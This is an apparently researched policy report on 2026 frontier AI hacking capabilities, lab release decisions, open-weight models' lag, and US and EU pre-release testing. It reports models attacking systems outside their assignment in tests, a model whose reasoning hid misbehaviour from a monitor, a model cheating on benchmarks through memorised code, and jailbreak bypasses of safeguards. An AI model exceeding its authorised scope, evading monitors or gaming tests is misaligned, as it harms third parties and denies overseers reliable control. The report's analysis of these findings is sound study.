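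If the monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI aims to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. The teams then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm before they are expected to stop the work. A model could therefore act for up to an hour after the monitors detect a problem. This is much better than discovering an attack days later, but isolation still has to prevent harm during that hour.

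### Conflicting evidence about Astra's own behaviour

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, with very difficult hacking tasks and decoy systems outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in about 55% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not train Astra directly on this test, but it had penalised unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

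AISI's simulations gave the opposite ranking. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card gives lower rates from AISI's tests, with 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The 12% and 29.2% figures probably come from different versions of the test.

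The two sets of results could both be right. The decoys in OpenAI's test were one kind of temptation, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind but not others. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, so a more skilled model could also score higher without making more attempts. AISI's environment was entirely simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility in its reasoning. AISI did not know whether Astra would have behaved the same way with real targets.

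The sharp fall with clearer instructions is encouraging, since users can tell an agent what it may do. But they will not always anticipate every boundary, and a rate of 2 in 500 still matters when very many agents are working. AISI designed its scenarios to be difficult, so neither rate predicts how often Astra would do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI has some evidence about ordinary work from replaying 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks. Its monitor flagged serious unauthorised behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

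This also weakens the monitoring that OpenAI added to the released product. That system can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but it runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action may finish before the system intervenes. OpenAI treats the model's own behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, so at release it relied heavily on its own tests of that behaviour, even though its system card included AISI's less favourable 12% result.

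### What separated the later decisions

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that by late September OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, not its hacking ability. OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation.

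On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, the model that found the Firefox and Linux flaws, and limited it to vetted users. The model was built to find and exploit flaws, so broadly refusing such requests would have defeated its purpose. OpenAI therefore had to control who used it.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI again rated the model Critical, but made it available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports large gains in internal tests of finding and exploiting flaws, additional filters for some security requests, and plans to expand Daybreak. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

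| Model | OpenAI's decision | Evidence that probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Broad release with most exploit work blocked | Better refusals, and good behaviour in OpenAI's own tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No October release | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Access for selected, vetted users | Skill at exploits that the model was meant to provide |
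| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broad release with extra filters and monitoring | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards despite greater hacking ability |

These differences in release came mainly from the evidence about each model's behaviour and safeguards, and from the kind of user each model was for. The Critical rating can't explain them, since OpenAI gave it to models that it released broadly as well as to GPT-6 Cyber. The reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra did not depend on a malicious user, so filters on dangerous requests would not have fixed it. To justify releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI therefore needed evidence that the new model stayed within its scope, as well as evidence that the filters worked.

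OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release a new model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a widely used index at a lower launch price. This competition gave OpenAI a reason to want a favourable safety judgment, but there is no public evidence that it changed the company's judgment.

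Models rated Critical also became cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. InfoCity reports that OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Sol, its everyday model, as Critical, and that it costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Sol only High in September. Within eight weeks, the company went from offering one expensive Critical model to recommending a Critical model for routine work.

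## Open-weight models and how long restrictions last

Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions reduce harm only while attackers lack an equally capable model without such restrictions. That model is most likely to be open-weight, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In 2026, the leading open-weight models were about 4–7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No published test shows an open-weight model clearly matching Mythos Preview at carrying out whole attacks.

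### How AISI measured the gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with two Chinese open-weight ones, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. It then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, so it was four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind Claude Opus 4.5. The gap had been 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

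The upper figure of seven months comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step range, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. The 4–7 month lag therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind on whole attacks.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although the two scored similarly on the short tasks. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep planning through a long attack. This matters because an attacker could make up for a missing skill with a tool or a hint, while poor planning would limit the model in almost any long attack. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also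 made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so the open-weight models may be slightly better than they appeared.

AISI's method has another limitation for a developer deciding how long to withhold a model. It starts with an open-weight model and looks back for a closed one with similar results, so developers can learn little from it about how long a closed model will stay ahead after an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the jumps Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

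### US government evaluations

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI combined several benchmarks into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to 91%, for example.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are part of a US policy of comparing American AI with rivals' AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a 2025 press release, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". AISI's similar finding makes it less likely that politics affected the result for GLM-5.2. The 2025 gap was large. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40% of the Cybench challenges, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

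In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best closed models.

| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
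| GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench, counting partial progress | 21.4% | 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest models |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 for the strongest US models |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones, completed runs | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two most reliable models |

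Kimi K3's one completed run shows that an open-weight model can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gives it a starting point inside. In April, Mythos Preview had completed three runs in ten. If the two models were equally capable, their four successes would split at least this unevenly 58% of the time, so these counts cannot show which model was better. Kimi K3 also failed to write any full exploits, which is stronger evidence that it had not caught up.

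### Whether an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview

Adding AISI's 4–7 months to a closed model's announcement or release gives a rough period in which an open-weight equal might appear.

| Closed model | Starting date | Period for an open-weight equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 |
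| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 March to 17 June 2027 |

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, one week into the first of these periods. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. If it kept to that plan, the parameters became public about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

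A month later, Anthropic warned in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", based on its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain this difference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that on 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none.

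Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged the leading US systems by around four months (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). This fits Anthropic's comparison with a model from April.

The match may still have been less close than the ExploitBench counts suggest. The software flaws in the benchmark are public, and GLM-5.3 had several more months than Mythos Preview to learn about them in training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in a different test by Irregular, code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. Mythos Preview's 14% success rate in Anthropic's test is also far below the 20 in 41 (about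 49%) that CAISI found for the strongest closed models. CAISI's average may include better models, and the set-ups differed. But if Anthropic's set-up drew out less of Mythos Preview's ability, GLM-5.3 would have looked closer to it than it was.

The evidence on whole attacks is more doubtful. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multistage scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly violated explicit restrictions, so a score based only on correct answers may overstate its skill.

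An open-weight model therefore probably came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits within the expected period, but there is no good evidence that one matched it at carrying out attacks from start to finish. GLM-5.3, the partial match, arrived less than three months after Anthropic forecast in June that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Project Glasswing gave defenders those 143 days as a head start over people who would use GLM-5.3 to write exploits. By the time GLM-5.3's parameters became public, open-source maintainers working at the pace of the first 45 days would have repaired about 308 (19%) of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

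### When to expect an open-weight Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives January to April 2027. The NCSC's Peter Haigh used a lag of 4–6 months, but predicted only that comparable open-weight models would probably appear "during 2027", according to Help Net Security. His wider range is sensible because Astra's most worrying result was a complete attack on a hardened network, and open-weight models have lagged further behind on complete attacks than on separate tasks. If the eight months between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were typical, an open-weight equal to Astra would arrive in May. One pair of models is too little evidence, so organisations that need a year to replace old systems should plan for January.

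Attackers who have private models also don't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. RUSI, a British defence research institute, published a commentary arguing that Mythos Preview's hacking ability would probably spread. The commentary noted that the Chinese security company 360 had reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. A government could have access to such a system long before the public had anything comparable.

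### Marginal risk

A release's marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. People who favour a release often argue that this difference is small. They reason that attackers will use the best tool they can get, so if an equally good model is already free to download, a new one adds little harm. Restricting the new model would inconvenience legitimate users without protecting anyone. The conclusion follows if the two models are equally useful to attackers and the first is already available.

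GLM-5.3 failed the second condition. In Anthropic's tests, no other open-weight model was close to it at writing exploits, and the closed models of similar or greater ability had safeguards or limited access. Z.ai could reasonably reply that another company would soon have released an equally capable open-weight model, so GLM-5.3 only brought the harm forward. If that release would have come two months later, the marginal risk is roughly two months of additional attacks. But this reply depends on a forecast, and the first release also makes the second one easier to defend. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises expected harm by 5% over the previous level, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise expected harm by 63%. A developer should therefore also compare its model with what was available at some fixed earlier date.

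Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many tasks with V4-Pro. These costs use the developers' advertised prices, but an attacker who wanted to avoid a provider's records would have to own or rent powerful hardware. Tom's Hardware says that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash needs less. Anthropic reported that this model combined two known browser flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

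Safeguards on a closed model still reduce harm while it is ahead of open-weight models. In the earlier invented example, attackers succeeded 4% of the time and expected harm was $8 million a year. Suppose the best open-weight model gives them that success rate, and an unrestricted closed model would raise it to 10% and expected harm to $20 million a year. If an equally capable open-weight model is released in five months, safeguards would prevent $5 million of harm before then if they stopped all of the extra successful attacks, or $2.5 million if they stopped half. After that, they would prevent almost nothing. By then the developer will probably have a better model, and safeguards on that model would reduce harm in the same way.

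There is little public evidence so far that GLM-5.3 has caused harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, says nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators might never learn which downloaded model an attacker used.

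### The dispute over defenders' access

Many defenders complain that the leading closed models refuse their requests while attackers can use open-weight models that refuse very little, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. The FBI found that DeepSeek models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX installations, which supports the claim about attackers.

OpenAI's figures from August support the first half. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. The version available through Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers in OpenAI's programme for defenders, answered 2%, so approval for that tier made almost no difference to this kind of work. OpenAI addressed this with a separate model for the upper tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered 95%. This works well for organisations that OpenAI admits, and for customers of the security companies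 that may build the models into their products, but it doesn't help a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and has no time to apply.

Z.ai used that gap to justify releasing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company presented the model as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

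In June, Anthropic responded to demand for wider access by admitting more organisations. It also offered trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had built to help its partners find flaws faster. It still wanted better safeguards before a general release.

The complaint is weakest just after a large advance, when a restriction keeps a new ability from most attackers and gives selected defenders time to repair important software. The complaint becomes stronger as open-weight models catch up, because the restriction then mainly affects people who follow the rules. Developers could therefore review each restriction whenever an open-weight model matches the restricted ability in independent tests. If an open-weight model caught up at writing exploits, that would justify relaxing the limits on writing exploits, but not those on carrying out whole attacks.

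### What a developer needs to know before an irreversible release

A developer that can withdraw a model can correct some of its mistakes. In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of producing $200 million of net benefit and a 10% chance of causing $3 billion of net harm. Releasing its weights immediately has an expected value of −$120 million (0.9 × $200 million − 0.1 × $3 billion). If the developer keeps control and can withdraw the model after 5% of the harm has happened, the expected value is $165 million. A $20 million test that reliably reveals the danger before release would raise the expected value of the open-weight option to $160 million. The example shows why an open-weight developer should pay far more than a closed one for good evidence before release.

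Part of that evidence concerns how capable other people could make the model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. It also reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. GLM-5.2's parameters had been public since June, so anyone with enough money and expertise could have tried similar training on it. A test of a model exactly as released would not measure what such training could add.

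The developer should also assume that determined attackers will remove the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten trials that asked it to develop exploits. Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's protections in 64–100% of simulated tests. When they altered the model itself, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell to 6%.

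Finally, the developer needs to know what attackers can already use, how soon someone else will release an equally capable model, and whether defenders have fixed the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding. The last is the hardest to find out because it requires cooperation with the companies and volunteers who maintain the affected software.

Z.ai reported no cyber or safeguard test results for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published CyberGym and ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3, admitted that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected, and spent the two-week delay evaluating safety with vetted security partners. The ExploitBench score is more useful, because CyberGym had shown only a modest gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that CyberGym's own paper reports 759 raw crashes but only nine zero-days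 confirmed by human review. Neither score shows what further training could add, or what result would have led Z.ai to keep the parameters private.

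## Government testing before release in the US and the EU

Most of the developers described so far made their own release decisions, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but governments began to take a larger part in 2026. Since June, the United States has invited leading developers to let officials examine their most capable models before release, in a voluntary process whose rules are mostly secret. EU law requires developers to assess and report serious risks, including cyberattacks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August. US officials can probably learn more about a model's hacking ability before release, while the Commission has clearer legal power to act on what it learns.

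### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump created the US process in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up four steps:

1. Agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, build classified tests of cyber ability. They choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
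2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

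The 30-day period in the order ends when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected users first, so a review of a model released this way would have to finish before those users received it. Thirty days is also a maximum, and a developer could offer a week or no time.

Officials must accept terms on confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property, including limits on how they use and disclose what they receive. These terms protect trade secrets and the public, because a model stolen from a government laboratory would be as dangerous as one stolen from its developer.

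The order states that this process does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce used export controls against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, any foreign person needed an export licence to use either model. This requirement took both offline, even though Anthropic did not need a licence to release a model.

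The order also covers defence. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws and decide which to repair first. He also told the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures address Project Glasswing's backlog of repairs and its exclusion of organisations with small budgets.

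### What changed after the May draft

Trump began his second term by revoking Biden's order on AI safety. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes his administration's later interest in testing to Claude Mythos Preview. By early May 2026, officials were reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

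Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". In *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Mitchell (2026) describes the May version as broader than the one he signed and reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, and other technology leaders. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump postponed the order because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

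It is unclear whether officials rewrote the order before Trump signed it. An editor's note to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. If Trump had declined to sign that same draft the day before, the delay changed very little. Officials may instead have already revised it, in which case the earlier, broader version has not become public. Either way, by the end of May the administration seems to have given up on mandatory review.

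### What is known about the framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the final version to a small group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). The White House has no plans to publish it.

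Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from the day of that meeting, gives most of the known details. The following table compares them with the published order.

| Subject | In the published order | Reported from the framework | Secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | The threshold, and what "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
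| Version tested | Models under development | A version as close to release as possible | How much a developer may change after the review |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | Officials from several agencies | Who they are |
| Security | Terms on confidentiality and theft | Secure storage, detailed access logs and limited access for employees | Whose employees, and how limited |
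| Early access | Developer and government choose partners together | No further details | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

These reports come from unnamed people with imperfect records. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the White House did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph the document, so they have mostly had to rely on memory. One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they would know when they were making one. That might work for the three or four largest developers, but a smaller company with one model that is unusually good at hacking would have little idea whether to come forward.

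Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets the limit on employees' access as restricting a developer's own staff from using the model during the review, but the reported wording could also refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, the framework would reduce the risk from internal use, which many earlier proposals ignored and which mattered in the Hugging Face breach.

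### Whether a review has changed a release

In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI warned that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman made this statement in July. He didn't say what the changes were, so the officials may have improved the safeguards considerably or asked for small adjustments.

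GPT-6 Astra was a test of the completed framework. Altman confirmed the government's review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not asked for any changes (The Next Web, 2026). The lack of requested changes is weak evidence that Astra was safe to release. Officials may have found no serious problem, but they may also have run short of time or thought OpenAI was already fixing what they found. There is no public standard for interpreting the lack of requests, and the account of the review comes from the company that wanted to release the model.

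If officials had a full 30 days to review Astra before its public release on 3 September, they must have started by 4 August, the day the White House presented the framework. OpenAI was still strengthening Astra's safeguards later in August, so officials either reviewed the final version for less than 30 days or spent part of the review on an earlier one.

According to CBS News, neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Outsiders therefore cannot count the models that passed without changes or those that developers delayed after a private warning.

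A separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies may produce more evidence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These controls are meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor can watch a company for much longer than 30 days, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

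### What government testers can add

The US government was testing unreleased models before the order. When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings with experts from across government.

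Government experts may know things that a developer's own testers do not. Suppose a model discovers ten zero-days in software that power companies use. The developer can judge how serious each flaw is, but an intelligence agency might know that a hostile state already exploits three of them. That would lower the marginal risk from that state, though not from criminals who lack the same exploits. Or the agency might know that one flaw affects a control system at hundreds of sites, which would raise the likely damage and make that flaw the most urgent to fix.

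Government testers could also copy the layout of networks they protect and see whether a model can break into the copy. They would learn more about real networks this way than AISI could from Zero Energy alone. Classified knowledge adds much less to an estimate of ordinary crime, since most of that evidence comes from police reports, insurers and security companies.

Secrecy limits the results' usefulness to developers. The order directs officials to share assessments "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model crossed the threshold but not which skill was responsible. The developer could then restrict the whole model, but would struggle to build a classifier for the specific danger.

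Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA also uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so it might not want a developer to fix every flaw the developer's model finds. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities review the standards. These centres would be independent of the AI companies, but less so of the Department of Defense, which sponsors them.

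SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted civilian scientists at CAISI, rather than the NSA, to do the testing, although Altman said the order "gets the balance right". CAISI could publish its methods more easily than the NSA, but it has no permanent legal standing, and Tom's Hardware notes that the administration removed one of its directors four days into the job. The NSA is more secure as an institution and knows more about foreign hackers. A joint review would make sense, but the order only requires officials to consult the institute that contains CAISI.

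### What 30 days allows

Thirty days is enough time to run existing tests. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, 12 runs would take about 21 days one after another, or less than two days in parallel. Astra's attack on a browser and AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex also took less than two days each.

The testing period before release is too short to produce some important kinds of new evidence. AISI took months to build Zero Energy, and RAND's trial with human users also took months. If a model solves every existing test on the first day, officials will know that they need a harder test but won't have time to build it. They also have to choose between looking for new problems and checking whether the developer has fixed the old ones. The dispute over a single bypass of Fable 5's safeguards took more than half the length of the testing period to settle.

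Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results because officials can examine the safeguards that users will encounter. But by then the developer may have announced a release date, reserved computing power and promised the model to customers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If officials reviewed the model's abilities earlier and then briefly checked the final safeguards, the developer would have more time to respond to the findings.

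### What EU law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The threshold is public, unlike the NSA's, but it is only a rough guide to hacking ability. For example, GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, although both were built from the same base model.

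The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce those risks. Providers must also protect these models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts some open-weight models from other duties, but not those with systemic risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the law. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show that they comply by other means. The code lists cyber offence as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The cyber risk concerns large and sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by making such attacks much easier for less skilled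 people or more damaging, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The code thus covers both uplift and automation, which also appear in developers' own thresholds.

A signatory has to define in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model with strong elicitation, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must usually also involve independent outside evaluators. By the time it puts the model on the EU market, it should give the Commission's AI Office a report that explains these results and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The first incident report is due within two days if the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

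The provider still chooses the acceptable level of risk. OpenAI could therefore make much the same argument for Astra to the European Commission as it made under its own framework, but it would have to give the Commission its reasoning and evidence. It is less clear how these duties apply to a model that attacks someone during testing, before the developer has offered it in the EU, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

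Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require stronger safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

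These powers were only four months old in early December. The AI Office can hold a private discussion, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, before it demands access to a model or changes to it. The public may therefore see little of how the Commission first uses its powers, much as with the US reviews.

### Who learns what, and who can act

| | US voluntary review | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|
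| Who receives the evidence | Officials from several agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models are covered | The Commission's AI Office |
| What they receive | The model itself | The provider's risk report; the model itself if the Commission demands access |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Notice of a large model within two weeks; the risk report by release; urgent incident reports within days |
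| Power to act | None under the order, though other laws may apply | Fines, required safeguards, restriction or withdrawal |
| What the public learns | Only what the government or developer chooses to disclose | Summaries where they are needed to manage the risk |

If a tester found a serious bypass of a model's safeguard ten days before release, US officials could tell the developer immediately, and the developer could repair the safeguard, delay the model or release it anyway. If the developer released it, the government would have to find another legal power to intervene, as it did with Fable 5. In the EU, the Commission might not see the evidence until the release, but it could then require a repair and punish the developer if it refused.

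The Commission would often act late on a closed model but could still limit the harm. If the model were open-weight, the Commission could fine the provider and stop official distribution, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The US framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. US officials can still test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but testing after the parameters are public can only help defenders prepare.

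### Arguments for and against voluntary testing

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. The administration produced a framework within 60 days of an order, while two years passed between the adoption of the EU's law and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Cyber ability changes so fast that a threshold written into law could be out of date before it took effect. The EU dealt with part of this problem by putting technical details in a code, which is easier to revise than the law. The US framework was quick partly because it leaves difficult terms undefined, and developers and officials now have to settle them case by case.

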